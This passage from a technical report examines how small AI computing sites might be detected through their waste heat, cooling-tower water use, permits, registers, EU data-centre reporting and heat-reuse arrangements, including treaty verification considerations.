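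*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarises a later study that used control sites and reached a different result. The study, led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation, covers 12 data centres near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, and 13 years of thermal images. After the data centres opened, the ground there was 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler during the day, because modern roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, without sunlight, the change directly above the buildings was negligible, and warming across clusters several kilometres wide stayed below 0.3°C.

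Jing's study also examined sites in dry and continental climates. Nights there became warmer during construction, before any servers were switched on. The study calculated that regional warming of the size Marinoni and colleagues reported would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the sites could release, which agrees well with the rough estimate above. A development company has an interest in such a result, and 12 Japanese sites are a small sample. Still, the control sites and the separate analysis of day and night make this the more convincing study.

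The results from Tokyo and Phoenix can be partly reconciled because satellites measure surface temperature, while the Arizona researchers measured air temperature. Warm air can pass over a neighbourhood without warming the ground much. But the air warming predicted in Jing's study is less than 1°C and limited to a few hundred metres, while the Phoenix measurements reached 2.2 K at about 500 metres.

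In a search for small sites, changed land cover is mostly a source of error. A new warehouse changes the surface temperature about as much as a new data centre of the same size, so comparing old and new images can show that something was built but not whether it is used for computing. Installing 1 MW of servers in an existing building doesn't change the land cover at all.

### Heat in water

Sites that release their heat into water may make that water warmer than its surroundings, though they have no warm machines for a satellite to detect. Zhang and von Hippel show infrared images of a lake beside the Russian plant at Ozersk, where reactor discharge was up to 15°C warmer than the rest of the lake. Teague and colleagues cite a study that tracked warm water from a roughly 5,900 MW Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km.

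In September 2026, Teague and colleagues asked whether satellites could detect an underwater data centre in the same way. They considered a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which would release 150 to 200 MW at a depth of about 35 metres. Their estimate divides the heat by the amount of water that flows past:

warming = heat / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

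If 200 MW of heat enters a current of 0.17 metres per second and mixes across a width of 100 metres and a depth of 10 metres, the water warms by about 0.3°C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in steadier regions, and coastal currents are usually much faster than 0.17 metres per second, which reduces the warming. Teague and colleagues conclude that infrared images would usually miss the cluster. The exception is calm, shallow water. In a lake with a very slow current, 150 MW would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes little with the cold water below.

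They doubt that HotSat-2 would change this, because it lacks the pair of longwave channels scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. That objection seems less important than the natural variation. Zhang and von Hippel note that verification usually needs only the difference between an object and its surroundings, and moisture affects two neighbouring patches of water almost equally.

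At a small site, the same formula gives much smaller numbers. A single 1 MW capsule 10 metres wide, in a current of 0.17 metres per second, would warm the passing water by about 0.015°C. In the calm lake it would warm the water by about 0.5°C, but only in a strip 10 metres wide, so the reading of a 100-metre Landsat pixel would rise by about 0.05°C.

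## How much water does a small site use, and who records it?

A cooling tower's water use leaves records that cover months and years, while a thermal image or a photograph of a plume captures one moment. The tower needs a steady supply of water, which a utility usually meters, and several public offices keep files on towers and their wastewater. Because the amount of water depends on the amount of heat, an outsider who obtains the right file can estimate the size of a site. This works only at sites that evaporate water, which most small sites probably do not.

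### From a megawatt to cubic metres

Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30°C takes 2.43 megajoules. If a tower released 1 MW of heat by evaporation alone, it would lose:

1 MJ/s / 2.43 MJ/kg ≈ 0.41 kg/s ≈ 36 m³ a day

A rule of thumb in the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *WaterSense at Work* (2012) gives nearly the same answer. It puts evaporation at about 1% of the circulating water for every 10°F (5.6 K) of cooling. To release 1 MW of heat while cooling the water by 10°F, a tower has to circulate 43 litres per second, and 1% of that flow is 37 m³ a day.

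The tower needs more water than it evaporates. Vapour leaves its minerals behind, and if they build up too far they form scale or corrode the pipes. Operators therefore drain some of the concentrated water, which is called *blowdown*, and add *make-up water* to replace everything the tower has lost. The ratio of the minerals in the blowdown to those in the make-up water is the number of *cycles of concentration*, C. Minerals enter only with the make-up water and leave almost only with the blowdown, so C is also the volume of make-up water divided by the volume of blowdown. Ignoring leaks and stray droplets:

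blowdown = evaporation / (C − 1)

make-up water = evaporation × C / (C − 1)

At four cycles of concentration, a tower releasing 1 MW of heat needs about 47 m³ (12,500 US gallons) of make-up water a day. EPA and the Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* both report that many systems run at two to four cycles, and EPA thinks six or more might be possible.

| Cycles of concentration | Make-up water for 1 MW (m³ a day) | Blowdown (m³ a day) | Litres of make-up water per kWh of heat |
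|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 36 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 53 | 18 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 47 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 43 | 7 | 1.8 |

The gain from more cycles soon levels off. Going from three to six saves 20% of the make-up water. (EPA says it also halves the blowdown, but its own equations give a cut of 60%.)

Some water also escapes as *drift*, fine droplets that the fan carries out of the tower. EPA puts drift at 0.05 to 0.2% of the circulating flow, or 2 to 7 m³ a day for 1 MW, but baffles in modern towers cut this to less than 0.2 m³ a day.

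*Water usage effectiveness* (WUE) is the water a site uses, in litres, divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, in kilowatt-hours. A site whose cooling tower removes only the IT equipment's heat would have a WUE of about 2. A water-cooled chiller adds its own heat, which raises the WUE to about 2.3.

Water use is proportional to heat, so a 0.1 MW site would need 4.7 m³ a day and a 10 MW site 474 m³. If a hotel uses 400 litres a day per room and a hospital 1,000 litres per bed, which are rough but typical values, a 0.1 MW site would use as much water as a guesthouse with 12 rooms, a 1 MW site as much as a hotel with about 120 rooms, and a 10 MW site as much as a hospital with about 470 beds.

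None of these amounts would surprise a water company, since many large buildings also have cooling towers. *Alternative Water Treatment for Cooling Towers* (2025), from GSA, the agency that manages US government buildings, says cooling towers account for 28% of the water used in commercial buildings on average.

### What the weather does to the figure

A real tower also releases some heat by warming the air, and the amount depends on the weather. The two days in the earlier table on plumes show the range. On the cold day, each kilogram of air warms by 25 K, which takes 25 kilojoules, and picks up 17.1 grams of vapour, which takes about 42 kilojoules. Evaporation therefore removes only 62% of the heat, and the make-up water for 1 MW falls to about 29 m³ a day.

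On the hot, dry day, the air enters at 38°C and leaves at 25°C. The tower must evaporate enough water to cool the air as well as the servers, and would need about 78 m³ if that weather lasted 24 hours. The same megawatt could therefore require 29 or 78 m³ a day, depending on the weather. In a cool climate, the daily average over a year will usually be below the textbook 47 m³.

Averages over many data centres are lower still because many of them have no tower. The best public evidence on sites of this size comes from the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which covers the first filings under an EU reporting law. Median annual use was 647 m³ of water and 5.4 million kWh of IT energy, an average IT load of about 0.6 MW. Dividing the first median by the second gives 0.12 litres per kWh, about 6% of what a tower would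 use. This ratio is so low that the typical European data centre can't be evaporating water for most of the year, although a ratio of two medians isn't the WUE of any actual site.

The averages are quite different from the medians. Average water use is 21,214 m³ and average energy use is 15.5 million kWh, which gives 1.4 litres per kWh. A few heavy water users probably pull the average up, but errors may also contribute. The average installed IT power in the same table is 17 MW, while the average energy use corresponds to a load of only 1.8 MW. Some operators may have entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts, and the Commission's consultants list misread units among the likely problems. Similar mistakes with litres and cubic metres would inflate the average water figure, so the median is the safer guide.

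### Sites that hardly use any

A closed loop with dry coolers circulates the same water for years. Microsoft said in November 2025 that first filling the cooling loop at its new AI site in Atlanta took as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and that it would replace the water only if its chemistry required it. That campus is far above 10 MW, but closed loops reuse water in the same way at smaller sites.

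At a 1 MW site the loop might hold 10 m³, an assumed volume for a small building with short pipes. Filling it once would take about as much water as the tower uses in five hours. After that, the staff's toilets and kitchen would probably use more water than the cooling. Ten employees using 50 litres each a day would use 0.5 m³ daily.

A low water bill is therefore no evidence that a building lacks computers. It is useful mainly alongside other evidence. If photographs show machines that could be either cooling towers or dry coolers, a year of near-zero water use rules out towers in regular operation. Checking water use in this way could have prevented a mistake like Epoch AI's at Fairwater.

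### From the water bill back to the heat

An observer who knows how much make-up water a site used can turn the calculation round:

heat = make-up water × (1 − 1/C) × 2.43 GJ/m³ / time

A monthly volume of 1,420 m³ implies 1 MW of heat if the tower runs at four cycles of concentration. If the operator runs it at two cycles, half of the water goes to the drain and the heat is 0.67 MW. At six cycles it is 1.1 MW. Weather causes larger errors. The same volume would mean 1.6 MW in a month of days like the cold one above, and 0.6 MW in a month of hot, dry days. An observer can correct for most of the weather error with weather records, so an estimate within a factor of about 1.5 seems achievable when the tower is the only large user of water.

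Sometimes an outsider knows only what a site spent on water, for instance from a company's accounts. GSA paid an average of $18.41 per thousand gallons for water and sewerage combined in 2023. At that price, a 1 MW site would pay about $6,900 a month. But GSA's regional averages ranged from $9.53 in the Rocky Mountains to $25.83 around Washington, DC, so a monthly bill of $7,000 would mean about 2 MW at the lowest price and 0.7 MW at the highest. Most utilities publish their tariffs, so anyone who knows the site's address can remove this error by looking up the local price.

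Other uses of water are harder to separate from cooling. A water bill usually covers toilets, kitchens and lawns too, and at a hospital with a server room, separating them would be practically impossible. The bill can also omit some of the cooling water. EPA encourages owners to feed cooling towers with water that condenses on air-conditioning coils, and the Department of Energy also suggests treated municipal wastewater. A site with its own well might buy no water for cooling.

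The most useful record may be the sewer-charge deduction that owners can request for evaporated water. Utilities normally charge as if all the water a customer buys comes back as wastewater, but a cooling tower evaporates some of it. EPA advises owners to ask their utility for a deduction equal to the make-up water minus the blowdown. That difference is the evaporation, apart from small losses to drift and leaks. An observer who has the deduction can multiply it by 2.43 GJ/m³ to estimate the heat removed by evaporation, without needing C. Water used in toilets and kitchens doesn't affect the result.

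Timing can also help identify what a cooling tower serves, as it does with infrared images. If hourly readings from a modern meter show that the tower uses water on winter nights, it probably doesn't serve an ordinary office, though it could serve a cold store or a factory.

### Permits and registers, from the smallest site up

Most of these records exist to protect rivers, aquifers or public health, so their thresholds are set in gallons or kilograms, and some have no threshold. The conversions here assume four cycles of concentration and that evaporation removes all the heat.

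A water connection has no minimum size, but it doesn't set a computing site apart from other customers. A pipe about 2 centimetres wide can carry the make-up water for 1 MW, and a pipe about 7 centimetres wide can carry enough for 10 MW. The utility may not need to know how the customer uses the water, and many utilities treat individual accounts as confidential.

Owners who pump their own water often need a licence, but the threshold varies widely from place to place. England requires one above 20 m³ a day, enough for a 0.4 MW site, and the Environment Agency keeps the licences on a public register. Virginia requires a permit in its groundwater management areas for 300,000 gallons a month or more, enough for 0.8 MW. New York State's general threshold is a pumping capacity of 100,000 gallons a day, enough for 8 MW.

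Whether a site needs a permit for blowdown depends more on where the water goes than on how much there is. The US Clean Water Act requires a permit to discharge any amount directly into a river or lake. Most small sites would send their blowdown to the public sewer. Federal rules require closer supervision of sewer customers that discharge at least 25,000 gallons of process wastewater a day, which is as much blowdown as an 8 MW site would produce. But non-contact cooling water doesn't count toward that threshold, so a site whose only wastewater comes from a cooling tower might never reach it. Local sewer authorities can set stricter rules, and some require a permit.

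Cooling tower registers come closest to what an observer of small sites would want. Droplets from the towers can spread *Legionella*, a bacterium that causes a severe form of pneumonia. After an outbreak in the Bronx in 2015, New York State required owners to register towers of any size. Owners must give the address, the manufacturer and model, the intended use and the cooling capacity in tons. At 4,396 watts per tower ton, a tower registered at 260 tons can reject about 1.14 MW of heat, which is the load from a 1 MW server room with a water-cooled chiller. New York City also publishes inspection results by address.

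Great Britain has had a similar duty since 1992, again without a minimum size. Owners must tell the local council where the towers are, how many there are and who is in charge of them, but they don't have to report the capacity. Each council keeps its own list, so a national search would mean approaching hundreds of them. France sets its threshold by the amount of heat rejected. Owners declare smaller evaporative towers and must follow a stricter registration procedure from 3 MW.

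Searching a register takes much less work than photographing a whole city, and the register includes towers under a roof or behind a screen. The search would still return a long list of hotels, offices and hospitals, so an observer would have to look for entries where the capacity is too large for the building, as in the earlier comparison of chiller fans and floor area. The register also omits dry coolers, because they pose no risk of *Legionella*.

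Chillers and air conditioners are subject to a different kind of record-keeping because their refrigerants can warm the climate. EU Regulation 2024/573 requires leak checks and written records for equipment whose refrigerant charge is equivalent to at least 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For R-134a, a common chiller refrigerant, that is 3.5 kilograms. If a chiller holds 0.25 kilograms per kilowatt of cooling (an assumed but typical value), the requirement starts at about 14 kW, so it covers practically every R-134a chiller in the small range. A separate threshold of 1 kilogram applies to some newer refrigerants. In the United States, a 2024 EPA rule set a threshold of 15 pounds from January 2026, or about 27 kW on the same assumption. The owner keeps these records and shows them to the authority on request, so they are far more useful to an inspector than to the public.

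Building and noise permit rules set no minimum size in megawatts. Where a council asks for a noise assessment, the file may list the model, quantity and sound level of the outdoor machines, which is enough to look up their capacity. Few other kinds of record could include a dry cooler. Data centres in the United States also normally need an air permit for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of generators at a site and the power of each. It warns that local governments differ in what they put online, and that rules vary even more between countries.

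| Record | Threshold | Equivalent site | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-tower register, New York | None | Any site with a tower | Partly public |
| Cooling-tower notification, Great Britain | None | Any site with a tower | Council; access varies |
| Refrigerant records, EU | 5 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | About 0.014 MW of cooling with R-134a | Authorities |
| Abstraction licence, England | Over 20 m³ a day | 0.4 MW | Public |
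| Groundwater permit, parts of Virginia | 300,000 gallons a month | 0.8 MW | Generally public |
| Tower registration, France | 3 MW of heat | 3 MW, with a simpler declaration below | Partly public |
| Water withdrawal permit, New York State | 100,000 gallons a day of capacity | 8 MW | Generally public |
| Closer federal supervision of sewer users, US | 25,000 gallons a day | 8 MW, but cooling water is usually exempt | Generally public |

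### What European data centres have to report

The water and equipment records above don't have to mention computers, but the EU has a law specifically about data centres. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report once a year to a European database if their installed IT power, the total rated power of their servers, storage and network equipment, is at least 500 kW. At 1 kW per H100, that threshold corresponds to about 500 H100s, well above the strictest treaty proposals, which start at 16. With hardware like that projected for the last building in Omaha, 500 kW would be 2,500 H100-equivalents.

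The form would provide much of the information that photographs can't. Operators have to report the site's location, its owner, the month it opened, its installed IT power, and the energy used by the whole site and by the IT equipment. They also report water, refrigerants, the temperature of the waste heat and how much of that heat somebody else uses. They must describe the cooling system's spare capacity using terms such as N+1 (one machine more than necessary) and 2N (a complete second set), which would show whether the second of two chillers on a roof is a spare.

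It is little help in recognising AI, though. Operators report their servers' computing capacity using a standard efficiency test, and the European Commission's consultants concluded that this measure may not capture the performance of servers with graphics processors, the chips most AI sites use.

The public sees almost none of this, because the regulation makes each site's data confidential and only totals and averages for countries and the EU are published. Averages for a particular size or type of data centre are published only if the country has at least three such sites. National governments can see the filings from their own territory, and the Commission can see them all.

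Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 has a lower threshold, covering data centres from 300 kW. It also sets efficiency standards and heat-reuse requirements. As passed, it allows fines of up to €100,000.

### How complete the filings are

By June 2025, 770 data centres had filed for the first reporting period, 35% of the 2,199 that the European Commission's consultants estimated existed. Of the 698 filings that gave a size, 643 were for sites of 10 MW or less, so most sites in the database are small.

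The 35% isn't a compliance rate, because the consultants took many of their country totals from a commercial directory in which operators list themselves, and they couldn't tell how many of those sites were above 500 kW. Germany's 335 filings were 73% of its estimated total, compared with 50% in France, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. Six countries contributed no usable data. Germany and the Netherlands account for more than half of all filings, and according to Uptime Institute (2024) they were then the only countries collecting the data through national schemes.

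Errors are common in the data that did arrive. The consultants considered the figures consistent for 77% of the sites. For the other sites, a regulator could use the addresses but shouldn't rely on the megawatt figures.

Sites that companies run for their own use may be the least well reported. In 2024, Uptime Institute counted 80 Dutch data centres that had reported, and only three were of this type. Most of the others rent space or computing to customers, so their business depends on people knowing where they are. A firm that installs AI servers in its own basement doesn't need to be visible in this way, and it may not realise that the law applies to it. By June 2025, company-run sites made up 29% of filings across the EU, so the Dutch figure may be low partly because the count was made early.

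Some figures are missing because companies refuse to report them. Uptime Institute reports that several of the largest cloud companies have declined to file, and have told the firms that rent them buildings not to report any building where they are the only tenant. EU law leaves penalties to the member states. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for transparency about the internet's energy use, wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for not reporting.

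The companies say they are worried about confidentiality, and the Netherlands gave them a reason to be. The Dutch parliament legislated for public release, and the government posted all the 2024 forms, site by site, although the Commission had assured operators that the database was secure. Both positions have some legal basis. The EU directive behind the regulation requires operators to publish information about their data centres themselves, except for trade secrets, while the regulation requires governments to keep the database confidential. Uptime's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round as well. Publication may therefore have reduced the number of filings elsewhere, a drawback for a regulator who would rather have complete data than public data.

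### A public label from 2027

The European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September 2026. It would give each reporting data centre a public label, somewhat like the one on a refrigerator. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and if they don't, the first labels will appear by 15 August 2027.

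The label grades PUE and WUE from A to G. A site gets an A for water at 0.1 litres per kWh or less, and a G above 1.0. A small site that relied on a cooling tower would use about 2 litres per kWh and get a G, while one with a closed loop and dry coolers should get an A. The label would therefore usually reveal the type of cooling, which observers otherwise have to work out from photographs. The law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) notes that a July draft replaced "drinking water" with "fresh water" in the definitions, so that river and well water would count.

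It won't give the size of the site. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a report in the Greek technology press, points out that total electricity use stays unpublished. But an observer who also has the water bill could calculate it, if the label prints the WUE value beside the grade:

IT energy = water used / WUE

A site that uses 17,300 m³ of water a year and has a WUE of 2.0 L/kWh would have used 8.65 million kWh, an average of about 1 MW. This estimate needs no assumptions about cycles or weather, because the operator's measurement already includes their effects. It doesn't work for dry sites, where water use and WUE are both close to zero and staff toilets may account for most of the water.

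The label is voluntary for sites below 500 kW, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt from reporting. The Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum performance standards, which might cover water.

### American states

The United States has no equivalent of the European database, and state attempts to create one have had mixed results. In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 93, which would have required data centres to report their expected and actual water use to their water supplier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules on the industry without understanding their effect on businesses and consumers. Water suppliers already have the meter readings but may not know which customers run data centres. For small sites, the bill's main benefit would have been showing suppliers which meter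 readings came from data centres.

Other bills wouldn't have applied to small sites anyway. Virginia's HB 1601, which Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed in the same year, concerned sites of 100 MW or more. A law Minnesota passed in 2025 includes an early review of water supply for data centres, but only for projects using more than 100 million gallons a year. By the formula above, a site of about 22 MW would need that much make-up water. Lawmakers have been worrying about aquifers and electricity prices, which a 1 MW site hardly affects.

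### The Dalles

The best-known dispute over such records took place in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people where Google has run data centres since 2006. In 2021 Google planned to build more and negotiated a water agreement with the city, under which it would pay $28.5 million to improve the supply. Residents wanted to know how much water the company already used, and *The Oregonian* newspaper asked the city for the figures.

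The city refused to release the water-use records, saying Google considered them a trade secret. The newspaper appealed to the county's district attorney, who decides such cases under Oregon law, and he ordered the city to release them. The city then sued the newspaper to keep the records closed. It settled after 13 months, in December 2022, and handed over ten years of data. Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water consumption.

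The trade-secret argument has some merit. The formula used for a small site converts 355 million gallons a year to very roughly 80 MW of heat. A competitor could use annual figures like this to track the campus's growth and, if it also knew the campus's electricity use, to judge how efficient the cooling was. A city also has to consider that future investors may go elsewhere if officials can't keep a business's data private.

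The argument for disclosure was that the water belonged to a public system in a region that had just been through a severe drought. The council was about to approve an agreement that would affect the supply for decades, and residents couldn't judge it without knowing how much water the largest customer used. A monthly total is also a weak trade secret, because it doesn't reveal designs or identify chips. Google has since published annual water figures for its own sites, which suggests that it can tolerate the disclosure.

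I find the public-interest case much stronger for a campus that uses a quarter of a city's water, as most readers probably would.

The case for disclosure is weaker for a 1 MW site. A site of that size in The Dalles would have used about 4.6 million gallons a year, well under 1% of the city's total, so residents would have had little reason to care. The newspaper also knew which customer to ask about. Someone looking for an unknown site would have to request the accounts of every large customer, and the privacy of hundreds of unrelated businesses would then count against disclosure. A regulator that could inspect utility records in confidence would avoid much of this conflict.

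### When the state is the one under suspicion

The discussion so far assumes that the government is helping the observer. If a company is running an undeclared site, officials can compare the tower register with water accounts, refrigerant records and building permits, and then send someone to look. Under a treaty between states, though, the government might own or protect the site. Every record in this section would then be held by the party being checked, or by a utility that has to obey it.

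The European rules exempt defence sites, which are the ones a rival would worry about most. A foreign verifier has no right to see the rest of the database either, and a state that wanted to deceive could leave a site out of a register.

Old records would be more trustworthy than new ones. The sites of greatest interest would house chips sold before a treaty began, and some of those sites will have filed for permits when nobody had a reason to lie. Anyone could already have copied the 2024 Dutch forms, so the government could no longer withdraw them unnoticed. Such copies can show that a building was a data centre in a given year, but not what is inside it today.

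A treaty could also require governments to include current files in their declarations. The verifier could then check the files against each other and against photographs. A tower visible from above but absent from the register would need an explanation. Falsifying one entry is easy, but the sewer flow, pumping records and purchases of treatment chemicals would all have to match it, so more people would have to know about the deception. It is hard to say how much protection this offers, because the missing water at a 1 MW site is about 47 m³ a day, which a city's ordinary leaks could easily mask.

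Inspectors who can enter a site don't need the state's figures. They can clamp ultrasonic flow meters to the make-up and blowdown pipes, without cutting either, and calculate the evaporation from the two readings. At a site with dry coolers, they would put the meters on the cooling loop and measure the temperature on both sides, which gives the heat directly.

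## Does selling the waste heat disguise a site?

The cooling systems above release heat into air or water close to the site. A site can also supply the heat to a customer, which is called *heat reuse*. The usual customer is a district heating network, a system of buried pipes that heats many buildings from a few shared plants. Siemens' *Connecting Data Centers and District Heating Networks* describes the basic layout, in which a flow pipe carries hot water to the buildings and a return pipe brings the cooled water back to the plant.

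Selling waste heat can partly disguise a site. When the heat warms other buildings, the site's own coolers may have little to do, so a busy site can look idle in an infrared image. But selling heat barely changes what a photograph shows and doesn't reduce the electricity the site uses. It also usually brings in a second organisation that measures the heat and pays for it.

### From lukewarm to hot

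Servers give off a lot of heat, but at a low temperature. Air leaving air-cooled servers is typically 35 to 45°C, and coolant leaves Nvidia's newest systems at about 55°C. That is warm enough to heat a swimming pool, which needs about 28°C, or a greenhouse with large heating pipes. Most heat networks run hotter, often at 70 to 90°C in winter, and many factories use steam at well over 100°C.

A few newer networks run much colder. The heating manufacturer Hoval describes "cold" networks at about 10 to 25°C, in which each building has its own heat pump. A computing site can warm such a network with only a heat exchanger, whereas for an ordinary network it needs a heat pump between the servers and the pipes.

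A heat pump works like the air conditioners and chillers described earlier, except that somebody uses the hot side. Its coefficient of performance (COP) is therefore the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses, and not the heat it removes. All the electricity ends up in the hot water too:

heat delivered = heat from the site + electricity for the heat pump

heat delivered = COP × electricity for the heat pump

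If the site supplies 1 MW of heat and the heat pump's COP is 4, the pump needs 1 / (4 − 1) ≈ 0.33 MW of electricity and delivers about 1.33 MW of heat.

The COP depends on how far the heat pump raises the temperature. Its theoretical limit is the hot temperature divided by the difference between the hot and cold temperatures, all in kelvin. Large machines reach roughly half that limit. The table applies this rule to 1 MW of server heat.

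| Coolant sent back to the servers | Water sent to the network | COP | Electricity for the heat pump | Heat delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28°C | 67°C | 4.4 | 0.30 MW | 1.30 MW |
| 28°C | 85°C | 3.1 | 0.47 MW | 1.47 MW |
| 45°C | 67°C | 7.7 | 0.15 MW | 1.15 MW |
| 45°C | 85°C | 4.5 | 0.29 MW | 1.29 MW |

The figure of 7.7 is probably too high, because heat exchangers take up a larger share of the temperature difference when it is small. Still, chips that accept warm coolant clearly make heat cheaper to sell. The heat pump also serves as a chiller, since its cold side cools the servers.

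### Who wants heat in July?

Servers give off about the same amount of heat all year, but homes use more in winter. In an illustrative case for a cool European climate, a 1 MW site supplies a small network of 1,000 flats, each using 8 MWh a year for heating and 2 MWh for hot water. The example assumes a typical monthly spread of heating and a COP of 4.

| Months | Average heat the flats need | Heat the site delivers | Server heat left over |
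|---|---|---|---|
| November to March | 1.6 to 2.2 MW | 1.33 MW | None |
| April and October | 1.1 to 1.2 MW | 1.1 to 1.2 MW | 0.1 to 0.2 MW |
| May and September | 0.4 to 0.6 MW | 0.4 to 0.6 MW | 0.6 to 0.7 MW |
| June to August | 0.2 MW | 0.2 MW | 0.8 MW |

Over the year, the flats take about two thirds of the server heat. The site has to release the rest outdoors, mostly in summer.

A site that sells its heat also needs somewhere to send it when the network is shut for repairs or the heat pump breaks down. If that happens on the hottest afternoon of the year, the backup must reject the full 1 MW. An operator who wants the servers to keep running therefore installs as much cooling as a site that sells no heat. With dry coolers, that means at least ten fans occupying 14 to 23 m². The operator could save money by accepting a smaller backup and slowing the servers during an outage.

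The mismatch shrinks if the network is much larger than the site. By the same assumptions, 6,000 flats need 1.37 MW for hot water alone, so they could take all of the site's heat even in July. A city network can absorb 1 MW far more easily than 100 MW, which gives small sites an advantage. But many cities burn rubbish all year and already have more summer heat than they can use, so heat sells for less in summer. Stockholm's heating company, for example, pays data centres more for heat as the weather gets colder.

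### Under a park in Geneva

The best-documented case in the small range is D4, a data centre that the Swiss cloud company Infomaniak opened in Geneva in November 2024. It lies under a park in a housing development and covers 1,800 m². SuisseEnergie's *Un centre de données invisible à Genève* (2026), a case report from the Swiss energy office, reports a maximum IT power of 1.25 MW and a planned PUE below 1.1.

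Infomaniak (2025) explains the system in a press release. Air leaves the servers at 40 to 45°C and passes its heat to water. Heat pumps cool this water from 45 to 28°C, and it then returns to cool the servers, so the site needs no chillers. On the other side, the heat pumps send water at 67°C in summer and up to 85°C in winter to a network run by SIG, Geneva's public utility. (SuisseEnergie gives 82°C as the maximum.)

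At full load D4 should use 12,000 MWh of electricity a year and deliver 14,900 MWh of heat. The heat exceeds the electricity only because the 12,000 MWh excludes what the heat pumps use. They must add the other 2,900 MWh, which implies a COP of about 5.1. That is higher than expected from the table above, possibly because two heat pumps in series can take some of the heat while the water is still well above 28°C. The figure may also be a little optimistic.

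These are design figures that assume full heat output all year. An output of 1.7 MW for all 8,760 hours comes to 14,900 MWh, with no allowance for maintenance or a warm summer. In January 2025 D4 was running at 25% of capacity, so it was delivering roughly 0.4 MW if heat output follows the load. Infomaniak expected it to reach full load by 2028.

Infomaniak says that D4 reuses 100% of its electricity as heat, while ebm-papst, which supplied the fans, gives 95%. Both figures are far above the two thirds in the example because Infomaniak looked for a network that could take the heat all year. In summer, the network uses it only for hot water. Infomaniak says the heat is enough for 20,000 people to take a five-minute shower every day, which is a plausible 2 kWh per shower.

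*A Matter of Vision and Planning* (Rice, 2025) reports that Infomaniak spent more than two years looking for a site with such a network. The project took four and a half years, instead of the company's usual two, and half of the building budget went on adapting the heat to the network's needs. An operator who needed a site quickly would probably choose dry coolers instead.

D4 still has a backup ventilation system that blows the heat outdoors when the network is unavailable. At full load, if the air warms by 20 K, the system would have to move about 57 m³ of air per second. At an air speed of 5 metres per second, that requires an inlet and an outlet of about 11 m² each. Somebody walking through the park could find openings of that size, but a satellite would probably miss them.

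### Other buyers

Bitcoin miners have sold heat in the same way, and their machines are a fair substitute for AI servers in this respect. In June 2024 the American mining company Marathon Digital, now called MARA, announced a 2 MW project in Finland that it said would heat a community of 11,000 people through the local heating network. But 2 MW is only about 180 W per person. If a Finnish resident uses 7 MWh of heat a year, or 800 W on average, the site could supply about a quarter of the community's heat, so the network could take nearly all of the site's heat for much of the year.

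The smallest projects don't need a heating network. In 2023 the British company Deep Green put an oil-cooled computer the size of a washing machine in a public swimming pool in Exmouth. The company said the computer would keep the pool at about 30°C for 60% of the time. Such a machine is too small to count as a small site, but pools are good customers for waste heat because they need low-temperature heat all year.

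In Hønefoss, Norway, the bitcoin miner Kryptovault has used its warm exhaust air to dry logs. Drying wood is one of the few industrial jobs that can use server heat directly. As a rough estimate, a dryer needs 1.2 kWh to remove each kilogram of water, so 1 MW of heat could remove 20 tonnes a day, enough to dry about 53 tonnes of fresh wood, or two lorry loads.

A hospital is another steady customer for waste heat. A member of Austria's upper house told Parliament that the Klinik Floridsdorf, a hospital in Vienna, gets all its heat from a data centre next door. The speaker gave no figures, and "all" is a strong claim because a hospital needs heat throughout the winter, even when equipment breaks down.

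It is harder for large sites to sell all their waste heat. BFE, the Swiss energy office, describes a 50 to 60 MW data centre in Volketswil that should eventually supply about 290 GWh of heat a year, equal to 58% to 73% of the 400 to 500 GWh of electricity it would use. The heat network's pipes are 60 centimetres wide. A 1 MW site with a heat pump could use pipes about 10 centimetres wide, before insulation, if the water cools by 30 K around the network.

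### What the law requires

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to ensure that data centres with a total rated energy input above 1 MW use their waste heat, unless the operator shows that this is technically or economically unfeasible. Because the threshold counts the whole site's power, a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 would cross it at about 0.7 MW of IT power.

The exception to the directive's heat-reuse requirement matters more than the requirement itself. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, says the directive requires only reporting and a cost-benefit analysis of heat reuse. The directive requires more than that, but Bitkom fairly describes what happens to an operator whose analysis comes out negative.

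Germany went further with its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, which set energy-reuse quotas for new data centres. The campaign group Greenpeace gives these as 10% of their energy from 2026, 15% by 2027 and 20% by 2028. The government now wants to loosen these rules. Germany also missed the October 2025 deadline for putting the directive into national law, and cloudmagazin (2026) reports that the EU has opened infringement proceedings.

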